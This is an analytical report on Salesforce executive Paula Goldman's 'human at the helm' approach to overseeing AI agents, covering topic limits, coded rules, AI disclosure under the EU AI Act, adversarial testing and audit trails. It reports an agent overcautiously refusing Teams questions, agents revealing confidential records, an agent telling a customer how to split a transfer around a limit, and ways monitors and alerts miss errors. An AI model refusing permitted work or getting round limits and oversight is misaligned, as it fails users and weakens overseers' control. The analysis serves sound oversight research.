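# Paula Goldman on "human at the helm" oversight and guardrails for AI agents

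## Why Goldman moved from "human in the loop" to "human at the helm"

Paula Goldman is the first chief ethical and humane use officer of Salesforce, an American company that sells software for managing sales, marketing and customer service. She had held the title for five years when Hinchliffe and Abrams (2024) profiled her that April in *Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer says AI needs guardrails*. She is also an executive vice president of product. Her Office of Ethical and Humane Use writes the company's AI principles and works with its engineers to find failures before a product ships. In Salesforce's *Achieving a Trusted Agentic AI Ecosystem* (2025), she lists reporting to a board committee among the checks on this work.

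An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and carries out steps toward a goal, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. Salesforce unveiled Agentforce, its platform for building and running agents, in September 2024 and made it generally available in late October. An Agentforce agent can answer a customer's question about a return and then process the return without an employee reading the exchange. Since early 2024, Goldman has been trying to define what people should do instead of reading such exchanges.

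### The argument of March 2024

Goldman made her case in Salesforce's *Trusted AI Needs a Human at the Helm* on 6 March 2024, half a year before Agentforce. The company's new product at the time was Einstein Copilot, an assistant that answered questions, drafted text and automated some actions. Goldman expected such assistants to turn into agents that operate on people's behalf, and she thought the stakes would change when they did. A bad product recommendation does little harm, whereas a misguided action on someone's finances or medical information may do a great deal.

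Goldman argues that people have to stay in control of AI because developers cannot always explain why a model does what it does, and they cannot eliminate every inaccuracy or toxic output. The familiar way to keep control is to have a human in the loop, who reviews or approves each output before it takes effect. Goldman says this is "sometimes just not realistic" with the newer systems. She concludes that people need controls that work across the whole system and should save their attention for the items that call for judgment, a role she compares to steering rather than rowing.

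The controls she offered were all Salesforce products. One lets staff write and preview a model's instructions, so that a single careful prompt shapes millions of outputs. Another keeps an audit trail and can alert staff when users give too many outputs a thumbs-down. Permissions control who and what can access customer data. She gave no figures for how many errors any of these catch.

That omission matters because the argument has a gap here. Reviewing everything may well be impossible, but it doesn't follow that the system will send the right items to a person. Suppose an agent works through 50,000 items (Goldman's own figure, from 2026; the other numbers are invented) and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take about 417 hours, more than ten working weeks. If software flags 500 items and the person checks only those, the job takes about 4 hours. But if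 500 of the 50,000 items are wrong and the flags catch 400 of them, the reviewer corrects 400 errors, spends 50 minutes on 100 false alarms, and never sees the other 100 errors before they go out.

Even a careful reviewer can't catch those 100 errors, because they never reach the screen. The company has accepted them in exchange for saving 413 hours of labour. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an error does, and 100 wrong tax filings are much more serious than 100 wrong delivery dates. A bored reviewer who checks every item over ten weeks and catches 80% of the errors also misses 100. But under Goldman's arrangement the result depends on the quality of the flags, which is hard to check. Reviewing another 500 items, chosen at random from those not flagged, takes another 4 hours and finds, on average, one of the 100 missed errors.

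She also assumes that a person adds something to the items that do arrive. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks. Adding people made the result worse where the AI was already better than they were, but the combination gained where it was not. This partly supports Goldman's plan to send people the novel and delicate cases, which they presumably still handle better than the AI. It also means that the right cases to send will change as the models improve.

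### From copilot to full automation

In March 2024 Goldman still wanted AI to be a copilot and not an autopilot. She repeated the line in April at a conference in London, where she warned that distrust could bring on the next "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest. According to Hinchliffe and Abrams, she also told the audience that a person's sign-off before a consequential decision was "no longer enough", and that a human should take part throughout the process. This is in tension with her March essay, which argued that people could not keep up with the work they had, because taking part throughout is more work than signing off at the end.

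Goldman seems to have responded by choosing when people should step in. Rogelberg (2024), in *The next AI winter could be caused by users' trust issues*, reported the term "mindful friction" from the same event, meaning deliberate pauses at points where a person ought to think. Salesforce's marketing tool, for example, generated a list of possible demographic groups for an email campaign and left the choice among them to the user. A warning appeared when someone's AI model drew on postal codes, which often track race and income.

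By June the idea had become a design standard. In Salesforce's *How Salesforce Builds Trust in Our AI Products* (2024), Goldman set out five "human-at-the-helm patterns":

- mindful friction
- signs that make people aware of AI-generated content
- safeguards against bias and toxicity
- explanations and accuracy aids, such as citations
- instructions that narrow what the model may generate, to reduce invented facts

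Some of the details are small. The "send" button is the same colour as "edit" so that it doesn't draw the eye first, and demographic attributes are unticked by default. The email tools require confirmation before a draft is saved or sent for human review, and Goldman promised more confirmation steps in Copilot, for instance before a change to data.

Mindful friction is the only pattern that makes a person stop and decide. The others inform the user or restrain the model. Most of the examples also depend on an employee looking at a draft. Goldman wrote that the same patterns would let people govern fully autonomous agents, but a design choice such as a button's colour has no effect when no user is there to press the button.

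Salesforce then moved from copilots to agents. The launch text for Agentforce, published in insideHPC's *Salesforce Unveils Agentforce* (2024), called copilots "now-outdated" six months after Goldman had presented them as the model. In late October she signed Salesforce's principles for agents, *How Salesforce Shapes Ethical AI Standards in the Agent Era* (2024). In it, she accepted that it is sometimes best to "fully automate processes", but said AI should support people where the work needs human judgment.

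She restated her position in September 2026, around the publication of her book *Manage the Machine*, whose concluding chapter is about keeping humans at the helm. In a live interview on 11 September with CXOTalk, a business interview programme (transcript titled *Salesforce's Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer*), she granted that editing an AI-drafted email before sending it is fine, but said this kind of review "doesn't really work for the world of AI agents". Nobody can practically verify 50,000 data points, she argued, and trying to "sort of defeats the point of having an agent". People instead need to set the parameters beforehand, be able to tell when something is going wrong, and have anomalies brought to them. She cited a friend, a partner at a law firm, who treats AI rather like a junior employee, giving it some freedom and enough context, looking at the result, and then widening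 its scope.

Goldman's argument against having humans review everything grew stronger over two and a half years. In 2024 she said it was sometimes unrealistic because human capacity is limited. In 2026 she said it defeated the purpose of the product. One explanation is that reviewing everything does defeat the purpose of agents, and Goldman adjusted to the technology. Another is that Salesforce now had autonomous agents to sell. The dates fit both explanations, and both may be true.

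### In the loop, on the loop, at the helm

On CXOTalk, Goldman also said that "human in the loop" emerged from the Cold War, when defence systems became able to detect incoming missiles and someone had to settle which decisions belonged to machines and which to accountable people. She thinks the public later took the phrase, perhaps wrongly, to mean editing whatever ChatGPT produced.

This is about half right. Hill and Gerras (2024), writing for the US Army War College, confirm that American leaders promised the public a "human in the loop" over nuclear weapons. But the phrase also has roots in control engineering. From the 1950s to the 1970s, researchers studied the human controller as one element in a continuous feedback loop, in tasks such as targeting, driving and flying. Wilson and colleagues reproduce part of an early diagram by Sheridan and colleagues in which a sensor, a controller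 and an actuator form a circuit, and a longer circuit includes a human operator. The loop is literal, with information flowing one way and instructions flowing back. The period matches Goldman's, and some of the work was military, but the engineers used the loop to describe control, not to assign responsibility for a missile launch.

The engineering sense of "in the loop" also makes her metaphor a little awkward, because a helmsman who watches the compass and corrects the rudder is very nearly the textbook human in the loop. Goldman describes someone closer to a captain who sets the course, leaves standing orders and returns to the deck only when called.

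The debate on autonomous weapons already had a term for something like that. In a May 2009 planning document, the US Air Force predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions, as Intentful's *Human In The Loop Required. Or was that On the Loop?* recounts. Three years later Human Rights Watch, which was campaigning against autonomous weapons, formalized the categories of in, on and out of the loop. The Air Force was partly interested in staffing. Its plan cut the pilots needed for fifty drone patrols from 570 to 150, the same kind of saving as in the 50,000-item example.

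*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) defines three levels of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the system acts only with that person's approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts independently while the person receives status updates and gives guidance. With a human out of the loop, the system acts by itself, perhaps after some initial guidance.

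"At the helm" is mostly a friendlier name for "on the loop". Goldman's version puts more emphasis on preparation, with a person choosing the agent's goal, ruling out certain topics and deciding in advance what should trigger a handover. In her version, software also picks out anomalies, so the person need not follow every update. Some of the approval required by "in the loop" remains. In ITP's *Q&A* of December 2024, a Salesforce product executive described a company rule that customers may not use its AI for legally significant decisions unless a human makes the final decision. The term is therefore a useful label for a combination of existing kinds of control.

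The package can also fail without anyone noticing. If the triggers are badly chosen and never fire, the person who set the goal has given only initial guidance, which counts as out of the loop under the aerospace definition. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* raises a related worry about military systems, that events often move too fast for a human to intervene at all. Limits set beforehand help, and a disputed refund, unlike a missile, can wait for a person. Intervening is harder when an agent alters thousands of records in a minute.

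Salesforce's own marketing did not always match Goldman's position. In October 2025, IT Brew's *What experts think about Agentforce's data privacy* set her comments beside the company's definition of agentic AI, taken from Sung's explainer *What is Agentic AI?*, as the technology that lets agents "act autonomously without human oversight". Taken literally, this contradicts Goldman's view that agents need oversight. For at least part of Agentforce's first year, a customer could have learned from Salesforce both that agents need a human at the helm and that they need no oversight. IBM's definition, which IT Brew quoted for comparison, has agents working with "limited supervision", which is compatible with Goldman's view. Salesforce's definition became compatible too. By August 2026, a new version of *What is Agentic AI?*, by Savarese, had agents operating "without constant human oversight".

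### Who is steering?

Swami Vaidyanathan, a viewer of the CXOTalk interview, asked who is setting the strategy when the person at the helm is accountable for it but AI now supplies much of what that person knows, faster than any leader can independently process it.

Goldman replied that sensible companies curate the data they point the AI to, supervise its output and make named people answerable for the results. She conceded that overreliance and "skill decay" are real, and said that some people now build in pauses to think before delegating a problem or accepting a recommendation. When the host, Michael Krigsman, pressed her on who is really at the helm, she said that "we are" and that "we have to be."

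The second of those sentences states a norm, which doesn't show that the first is true. Curation improves the data, but the AI still selects and summarises it, and a leader who sees only the summary cannot tell what it left out. Accountability usefully settles who takes the blame, but it doesn't give anyone an independent view.

Goldman's examples are more convincing than her general answer. Nike used AI in designing a shoe for a marathon runner, who saw holes at the back and knew from experience that they would collect dirt. IKEA's designers kept getting clichés when they asked AI for a new kind of couch, until they started with their own ideas (a campfire, a gathering place). Goldman's team has started to call this "human goes first". In both cases, somebody had knowledge or ideas that did not come from the AI and could check its output against them.

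That works for a runner who can inspect the shoe. It works less well for the executive in Vaidyanathan's question, who sees only a summary of the market and has nothing to inspect directly. Writing down a view before reading the AI's would help the executive too. But it takes time and has to be done case by case, and Goldman moved away from "human in the loop" because people do not have the time.

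## Limits set before an agent acts, and telling people it is an AI

If nobody reads an agent's messages before they go out, the limits people set beforehand have to prevent many of the mistakes a reviewer would catch. In her October 2024 essay for Salesforce, Goldman groups these limits under five principles and names the Agentforce features meant to support each one.

| Principle | What it asks for | What Agentforce offers |
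|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct results, and a way to check doubtful ones | Topic classification; answers drawn from sources that users can check |
| Safety | Less bias, toxicity and harmful output | A toxicity detector; standing instructions that narrow what the model will respond to |
| Honesty | Consent for the use of data; openness about AI-made content | Standard notices in agents that write to customers |
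| Empowerment | Good handovers, and AI in a supporting role where work needs judgment | An assurance that people control high-risk decisions |
| Sustainability | Models no larger than the task needs | Smaller models tuned to particular jobs |

Smaller models may save energy, but they don't restrain an agent. The essay names no specific feature under empowerment. Topic classification is the main restraint. Goldman told CXOTalk in 2026 that accuracy had moved to the top of the list because models invent facts and vary their answers. She also said that choosing an agent's goal and switching topics on or off is the most important step in setting it up.

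### How a topic limits an agent

A topic is a category of job with its own instructions and permitted actions. Kharrat and van Leuken, two Salesforce product directors, explain how topics work in a guide for people who build agents. Salesforce renamed topics "subagents" in April 2026, but they work as before.

Suppose a customer of an online shoe shop asks where her order is. A language model compares her message and the conversation so far with the name and short description of every topic, and picks the closest match, in this case order status. The agent then receives that topic's instructions and a list of its actions, such as finding an order or predicting a delivery date. The model chooses an action, reads the result, and either chooses another action or drafts a reply. Before sending the reply, the system checks that it is based on what the actions returned.

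The shoes arrive, but they are too small, and she writes that she wants to send them back. The agent matches each new message to a topic, so it moves to the returns topic, which has an action that opens a return. It could not have opened one while in the order status topic, which did not include that action.

Then she asks whether she can deduct the shoes as a business expense. No topic covers this, and Salesforce has given different accounts of what happens next. Salesforce's *5 Ways To Build Trustworthy AI Agents*, an unsigned article on the work of Goldman's office, says that anything outside the listed topics goes to a person's queue. Kharrat and van Leuken say the message goes to a hidden "Off Topic" category, which has no actions and only helps the model word a suitable reply. Salesforce's *How we build trusted AI* describes controls that steer the conversation back to the permitted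 scope.

These accounts are compatible if the shop has added its own instruction to hand such questions over. But then the shop has to arrange the handover to a person, and if it forgets, its customer may get only a polite refusal. None of the three accounts describes a complete safeguard against wrong answers either, because a model whose actions have been taken away can still write a wrong sentence about tax.

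### Wrong matches and over-strict rules

A language model matches each question to a topic, so the match can be wrong. Kharrat and van Leuken give the example of a customer asking about the warranty on a watch. None of the agent's topics covers warranties, so the model picks order management as the nearest. This works out well, because the agent looks up the order, finds that the customer bought two watches, and asks which one she means. But picking the nearest topic could also keep a question from reaching the person who ought to answer it.

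They advise builders to have no more than about ten topics, with descriptions that differ clearly in meaning, and concede that no numeric measure of that difference exists. They also point out that the model matches messages to topics using only each topic's name and description, so an administrator who tightens a topic's instructions does not change which messages are matched to it.

Salesforce saw a misreading of this sort on its own help site, where it began using Agentforce in autumn 2024. According to Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team*, when customers mentioned trouble with their "live chat", a Salesforce product, Agentforce treated them as if they were asking to chat with a human engineer. That mistake is fairly harmless, since it errs towards involving a person.

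Salesforce also found on its help site that limits can be too narrow. After the agent once recommended a competitor's product, the team told it not to discuss competitors and drew up a long block list. When customers then asked how to connect Microsoft Teams to Salesforce, the agent refused to help because Microsoft was on the list. The team replaced the list with an instruction to act in Salesforce's best interest and "by extension" the customers', as Salesforce put it in a review of the first year. The company concluded that agents do best when people tell them what to achieve rather than how to do it.

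The episode is credible because Salesforce embarrasses itself by telling it. A list of names is a poor filter, since "Microsoft" appears both in questions about switching to a rival and in questions about making two products work together. But the replacement also has a weakness, because the model now has to settle conflicts between Salesforce's interest and the customer's. Their interests coincide when she wants help with Teams, but may conflict when she asks whether a cheaper product would do. Salesforce published no figures on how often the model settles such conflicts well, or on how many legitimate questions the old list blocked.

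### Joining fixed rules to a variable model

As of 2026, Goldman wants agents to use a language model to interpret what people mean and fixed rules to limit what the model can draw on and do. A language model is probabilistic, so the same question asked ten times may get ten different answers. She thinks that is great for creative writing but much less so for a multinational that needs one consistent answer on a matter with legal implications. A deterministic system gives the same result every time but works badly with people. Her example is the old telephone bot that doesn't recognise a caller's phrasing and leaves the caller stuck in a loop.

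The argument is sound, but some of her examples blur the distinction. She listed brand colours and image proportions beside an instruction not to make up facts about a product. Software can measure an image's proportions and reject the wrong ones, but the instruction is a request that the model may fail to follow. Chris Petersen, a viewer, asked her whether the deterministic controls sit inside or outside the language model. She replied that they are about "setting the box" and then talked about designing the work around the AI, which did not answer his question.

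Goldman wrote in an October 2024 essay that topic classification would "ensure reliable results". By Salesforce's own later account, that was too strong. According to a Salesforce guide for software architects, a prompt telling the model to "always run" an action is only a suggestion. In the earlier version of Agentforce, the model made every decision as it went, from interpreting a request to choosing the next action. An action could run fixed code, but the model still chose whether to use it, and nothing could enforce a sequence of steps.

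Salesforce (2025) introduced its remedy that October: Agent Script, a language in which a builder writes some instructions as code, which runs without the model, and others as prompts, which the model interprets. It has been generally available since February 2026. The architects' guide gives the example of a bank transfer. The agent asks for the two accounts and the amount. Code checks that all three are present and valid, and compares the amount with a limit. Until every check passes, the platform leaves the transfer off the list of actions that the model receives, so nothing the customer writes can get the model to call it. According to the guide, the model must never record that the checks have passed, because the safeguard would then depend on the model again.

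A coded rule is an improvement on a prompt, and probably the strongest control in the whole approach. But it enforces what its author wrote, which may differ from what they wanted. In the same example, a customer who asks to send more than the limit gets three options, one of which is to split the sum into several transfers. That's helpful if the limit reflects a technical cap on a single payment, but if the bank set it to contain fraud, the agent has told the customer how to get around it.

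Fixed rules can also fail to run. According to the architects' guide, if a builder has marked an action's output for direct display to the user, the system leaves the reasoning step at once and skips any code placed after the model's reasoning. Kharrat and van Leuken write that such code will always execute, so a builder who had read only their document might have a compliance check that is sometimes skipped. The guide suggests moving essential checks to the start of the next step.

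The two guides also differ on where to start. The architects' guide recommends using code wherever possible. Kharrat and van Leuken require code for things like payments and proof of identity, but otherwise suggest starting with the model's own judgment and adding code where problems appear in the logs. Some limits are therefore set only after the agent has made mistakes, which is tolerable for low-stakes tasks such as answering questions about shoe sizes.

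### Who is responsible for the limits

An agent can match every message correctly, run every rule, and still do damage because someone allowed it to do too much. Suppose the shoe shop gives its returns topic a refund action with no maximum, and the agent pays back €4,000 on a €40 pair.

Brian Soby, chief technology officer of the security company AppOmni, told IT Brew that Agentforce doesn't do "crazy things out of the box" and that an agent can do only what the customer has given it the ability to do. That can include almost anything on the platform. Soby advised companies to do a proper security evaluation and ask exactly what they have allowed.

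Goldman similarly advises people to think through possible failures before letting an agent write information as well as read it. An agent that looks for duplicated work between departments may be useful, but she would keep it away from financial transactions and employees' medical records, and let managers decide what to do about the duplication.

Soby's point puts the first responsibility on the customer, which makes sense because only the shop knows how large a refund is too large. Goldman divides the work similarly. She says Salesforce should ship technology that doesn't "go off the rails" or break the law, and customers then "paint within those lines". Under Salesforce's current principles, customers can adjust guardrails and oversight settings to their own tolerance for risk.

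Salesforce is still responsible for more than the outer limits, because it chooses the default settings, decides how clearly a builder can see what a permission allows, and writes the documentation. If a shop relies on Salesforce's written assurance that a check always runs, and it doesn't, "the customer gave them the ability" is a poor explanation of what went wrong.

Some limits are much easier to get right. Administrators can cap how often the sales agent emails people, and *5 Ways To Build Trustworthy AI Agents* gives 100 messages to one prospect in a minute as an example of something to prevent. Software can count emails without interpreting anything, so a fixed rule works well here. Recipients can also opt out of further messages, and they control this limit themselves, unlike most of the others.

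### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

The shoe shop's customer did not choose the agent's limits and cannot see them, but she is told that the agent is an AI. Salesforce says its sales agent includes two notices of this in its emails by default. One appears within the first two sentences, and the employee who oversees the agent can edit it. The other is below the signature, and nobody can edit or remove it.

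Readers are therefore less likely to reach the notice that Salesforce guarantees than the prominent one, which a sales team controls and may have reasons to make vague. Salesforce advises customers not to pass the sender off as a person. Speaking for the company in June 2024, Goldman said its AI Acceptable Use Policy also requires customers to disclose when people are interacting directly with an automated system. She didn't explain how Salesforce finds out whether they do.

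Even from a clear notice that software wrote a message, the recipient can't tell whether a person read it before it went out, which under Goldman's model is often the more important fact. She also can't tell what the agent knows about her, whether it has the authority to promise a refund, or who is responsible for mistakes. A line such as "No one has checked this message; reply HUMAN to reach our staff" would be more informative than "AI-generated".

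The agent's manner can also make the notice less effective. *How we build trusted AI* advises designers not to imply that a system has emotions. On the help site, however, Salesforce's staff found the early agent too robotic compared with human engineers, who say they are sorry about a customer's problem. In spring 2025 they hired a conversational designer to give it what she calls "more heart". Goldman has said that reassuring words from an AI are not the same as a person's empathy, but a customer who reads a warm apology above a small notice may confuse them.

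Salesforce says in its current principles that people should know when they are dealing with an AI, but it also warns against "unnecessary or excessive signals". The warning is reasonable because people stop reading notices that appear everywhere, but it lets companies that might prefer fewer notices decide how many are excessive.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless the context makes it obvious, according to Glenbrook's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*. National authorities have been able to enforce this rule since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system counts as high-risk, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed other parts of the Act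 but did not change this date.

Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Under the amendment, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), systems placed on the market on or after 2 August 2026 must comply from that date, and systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026.

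The European Commission's guidelines on these duties are not legally binding, but they indicate how it interprets the law. Henna Virkkunen, the vice-president responsible, named AI agents alongside chatbots when the European Commission (2026) published the guidelines in July. Friedman (2026), in *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling*, warns designers that "sparkles" icons are not enough. Salesforce uses such an icon to tell people working inside its software that they are using generative AI. A shoe shop's customer would not see that icon, so the notices have to fulfil the duty to tell her.

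Article 50 also makes the provider of the system responsible for telling people they are dealing with an AI, whereas Salesforce's Acceptable Use Policy tells its customers to do so. If Salesforce is the provider, it probably can't meet that duty just by passing it on in a policy, and the default notices become part of its own compliance. It is less clear who the provider is when a shop assembles its own agent from Salesforce's parts.

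## Testing an agent before release and watching it afterwards

Unlike an ordinary program, an agent may pass a test today and fail the same test tomorrow, because a language model's answers vary. Suppose the shoe shop's agent misstates the returns deadline in 5% of the conversations where a customer asks about it. A tester who asks once has a 95% chance of missing the error. Asking 20 times gives a 64% chance of catching it, and reaching 95% takes 59 attempts.

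Customers also ask the same question in different ways. Goldman told CXOTalk that a company can use Agentforce to try perhaps 20 variations of a question before release and see whether the agent answers them all by the same rules. This is a good test as long as somebody has also written down the right answer, because an agent could give the same wrong answer all 20 times, such as telling customers they have 60 days to return their shoes when they have 30.

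In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Salesforce researchers Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) measured how much results vary by giving sixteen AI models the same 555 business tasks in three separate rounds. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, completed an average of 85.5% of the tasks per round, but only 78.2% in all three rounds. It failed 121 tasks at least once, and on average failed each of those about twice. Failures therefore cluster on certain tasks, and a tester who repeats each task a few times will probably find them. An error that occurs once in a thousand attempts is much harder to find before release.

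### How Salesforce tests its agents

Salesforce's first *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025), which Goldman introduced with Sabastian Niles, the company's president and chief legal officer, gives the fullest account of the company's process. A product team first fills out a questionnaire about what it is building, Goldman's office scores the answers, and the riskier products get a closer review. The office files ethical problems as bugs in the engineers' tracking system, each with a severity score and a deadline, and an unresolved bug can delay or block a launch. That gives the office some power over launches, though the report doesn't include how often it has used it.

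Testing starts with benchmarks that score a model on qualities such as bias, privacy, truthfulness and robustness. When a score falls below a certain range, the office moves to adversarial testing, feeding the system hostile or misleading inputs to find failures. For instance, a poor toxicity score doesn't show what kind of toxic content the model produces, so testers use these inputs to find out. Using benchmarks to decide where to test further saves effort, but problems that no benchmark measures may get less attention.

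People write some of the attacks in hackathons and in "bug bounties" that pay them for finding flaws. Software then applies "fuzzing" to the successful attacks. It generates random variations of them, sends these to the model, and marks each response as a pass or a failure. The testers also look for cases where a well-meaning user gets a biased or harmful answer by accident.

For that last kind of problem, Salesforce added "employee trust testing" when it launched its service agent. Employees from different backgrounds invented detailed customer personas, played them in realistic conversations, and looked for bias, inconsistency and cultural blunders. This can reveal problems that a list of attacks would miss, but employees may not act as real customers would. The report doesn't include how many employees took part or what they found. According to the report, Salesforce also hired outside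 experts to attack two other products, a coding assistant and a research model.

### What 8,000 inputs can show

Salesforce says it tested its agents with more than 8,000 adversarial inputs before launching Agentforce. Neither the article that reports this figure nor the testing chapter of the Impact Report gives the number of inputs that made the agents fail. Without that number, the figure mostly shows how much testing Salesforce did, rather than how well the agents performed.

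Even if the agent passed all 8,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 375 per million similar conversations. This assumes that every input has the same chance *p* of causing a failure, independently of the others. The chance of 8,000 passes in a row is then (1 − *p*)^8,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/8,000, or 0.000375. The true rate could be far lower, but the result would also be consistent with about one failure a day at a shop that has a million such conversations a year.

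The bound gets worse if the inputs resemble one another, as inputs produced by fuzzing do. Suppose the 8,000 consisted of 400 attacks in 20 wordings each (an invented split), and all the wordings of an attack tended to succeed or fail together. The test would then be little more informative than 400 independent trials, and the bound would rise to 7,500 per million.

Real attackers also search for weaknesses rather than choosing inputs at random. When the agent refuses, they change the wording and try again, and they tell each other what works. If one phrasing in ten million gets through, 8,000 random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. Few ordinary customers, however, are trying to break the agent, so a failure rate on hostile inputs would probably overstate their risk.

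Salesforce also tested its own agents before launch, but a customer's agent is different because the customer writes its own instructions and can choose among models from different companies. Härtfelder notes in *Salesforce*, a German technology news report from 2026, that this shifts some of the responsibility for quality and security to the customer's administrators. The shoe shop can't use Salesforce's result in place of testing its own agent, even if Salesforce publishes that result one day.

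### How agents perform on business tasks

Salesforce's researchers have published far more numbers than its launch material did. For *CRMArena-Pro* (May 2025), Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues filled Salesforce's software with about 84,000 records of two fictitious companies and tested nine models on 4,280 queries. The best model completed about 58% of the tasks when the request included all the necessary details, but the best result was about 35% when the agent had to get missing details from a simulated user. The researchers examined 20 of the leading model's failures in those conversations, and in 9 it had not collected all the information it needed.

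The agents also almost never refused requests for confidential information, such as another customer's order. When the researchers added an instruction to refuse such requests, the leading model refused 24% of them in the simpler setting, and its score on customer-facing tasks fell from 39% to 33%. That is a good reason to use permissions to keep an agent from reading records it shouldn't reveal.

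Those models are now old. In the latest results, from October 2026, Banerjee and colleagues reported first-round success rates between 64.3% and 83.6% for the sixteen models they tested. These higher scores aren't evidence of improvement on the earlier 58%, because the tasks, the models and the grading all changed. Customer support, which Goldman names as one of the areas where agents fit best, was the hardest of nine areas for every model, with an average score of 56.4% and a best score of 68%.

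The two conflict less than they seem to, because the benchmark includes ambiguous and hostile requests, whereas Goldman has in mind questions like "where's my order?", which companies have seen many times. The researchers also ran the models at low reasoning effort and in their own test setup instead of Agentforce. Still, 68% is a poor score for work that nobody reviews, and a company that counts on getting easy questions needs to know what share of its questions are easy.

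In one trial, an agent put through a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply to the customer was fine, and it had used the right actions in the right order, but the customer's loyalty balance stood at 310 points instead of 155. Only a check of the stored record caught the mistake. For the four systems the researchers examined this way, grading the replies alone would have inflated the success rate by about 11 percentage points. A supervisor who reads only an agent's conversations would be misled in the same way.

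Counting broken rules can mislead too, because an agent that does nothing breaks none. On the 165 tasks with an explicit prohibition, the agents respected it in 91.2% of trials but completed the whole task correctly in only 66.8%. The model that obeyed prohibitions most often ranked fourteenth of sixteen overall.

All of the evidence above comes from Salesforce. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is an outside review of what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. It found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Business agents had the most gaps, with 66% of the safety information missing.

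The AI Agent Index's *Agentforce* entry lists "None found" for safety results, outside testing and monitoring of an agent's actions. This means only that the researchers found nothing public; Salesforce may have done work it didn't publish. The entry seems too harsh in places, because the Impact Report describes adversarial testing and a log of agents' actions. But the Index's finding on safety results fits Salesforce's own documents, which describe testing without reporting results.

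### What the audit trail records

Goldman says an audit trail "gives you receipts". According to Salesforce, it logs what an agent did, why, and what data or inputs influenced the decision. Goldman adds that it separates what a person said from what the AI did, which matters once several employees and customers deal with the same agent.

If the shoe shop's agent refunds €400 on a €40 pair, a manager could use such a log to find the customer's message, the order the agent looked up, and the refund it issued, including the amount. The log is least reliable for finding out why the agent acted as it did. It can show which instructions and data the model received, but the model's own explanation of a choice may not match what produced it.

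The log becomes useful for supervision when software uses it to flag possible problems. One thumbs-down means little, but if customers normally dislike 2% of the agent's answers about returns and the figure rises to 6% in the week after a policy change, someone should look at those answers. Similarly, if employees keep correcting the same sentence in the agent's drafts, they have probably found a mistake.

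Both signals weaken as agents become more autonomous. Employees can edit only the drafts they see, so a company that moves from copilots to agents loses one of its better warnings. Customers can still rate the agent, but they can only complain about errors they notice and dislike. A customer who is wrongly told that she has 60 days to return her shoes may well give a thumbs-up.

Because nobody can read all of this data, Goldman advises companies to decide in advance which categories of risk they care about and to set alerts for anomalies in them. The shop might ask for an alert on every refund above €200, for example. Such alerts catch problems that somebody anticipated. Software can also look for departures from the usual pattern, but it would miss an agent that has been doubling loyalty points by mistake since its first day, because the mistake is part of the usual pattern. Checking a random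 sample of finished cases against the stored records could find that error, and would be worth doing even when no alert has gone off.

Some of the software that raises alerts also makes mistakes. Härtfelder points out that checks for invented facts rely on probabilistic models, as the agent does.

An agent's actions can also be hard to monitor even when they are all recorded. In the Impact Report, Salesforce admitted that its sales agent's emails were stored in the separate records of individual sales prospects, which made it hard for a manager to see the whole picture. Dashboards for human-at-the-helm oversight were still in development in February 2025. Until they were ready, Salesforce kept a human in the loop by having the agent send its emails in delayed batches by default, so that a manager could review them first.

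### Could an outside auditor rely on it?

A viewer of the CXOTalk interview asked whether a customer could hand this trail to an outside auditor who doesn't trust the software, and whether it would hold up. Goldman said yes, and that the data is more or less in the right format, but she called the field "very nascent". She expects auditing to become more precise as each line of work develops its own measures, because success in sales differs from success in human resources. In an earlier interview, *From Code to Conscience*, she had said that the market for tools to monitor AI was young and needed better logging.

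Goldman's admission is more convincing than her affirmative answer. The software wrote the log, so an auditor who distrusts the software has to establish that the log is complete and unaltered. Comparing it with records from other sources, such as the bank's list of refunds, would help. Goldman didn't say how Salesforce supports these checks.

The auditor would also need to find out which safeguards were on at the time. Härtfelder says Salesforce's system replaces personal details with placeholders before a request reaches an outside model. According to a footnote in the Impact Report, this masking is disabled for agents. Salesforce may have changed the setting between the two descriptions, but a bank that has to prove what happened to a customer's data in March 2025 can't do so from a general description.

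### Can people supervise from a distance?

Goldman's main example of overtrust is lawyers filing briefs that cite cases invented by AI. She told CXOTalk that when lawyers first got into trouble for this, she thought it was a novelty and that people would soon learn to avoid it. But it kept happening, and by September 2026 an online tracker listed "well past 1,000 cases".

She was right, if slightly out of date. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, created the tracker. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put its count at 712 decisions in late December 2025. The count had passed 1,300 by April 2026, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*, and 2,000 by November, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

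The count is weaker evidence about lawyers than Goldman's account suggests, because most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks notes. Many of them can't afford a lawyer and may not know how to look up a case. More people also use AI now, and judges know what to look for, so the rise doesn't show that people are getting more careless. Still, the cases show that three years of publicity and court sanctions have not ended the problem.

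Goldman concludes that people need to lean more on human accountability and oversight, but the people who filed these documents were already accountable. In the best-known case, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 who were responsible for the brief and had its text in front of them. Their failure as humans in the loop supports Goldman's doubts about relying on that kind of review, but it doesn't show that a human at the helm will do better. Someone supervising thousands of actions through alerts sees much less of each one than a lawyer sees of a brief.

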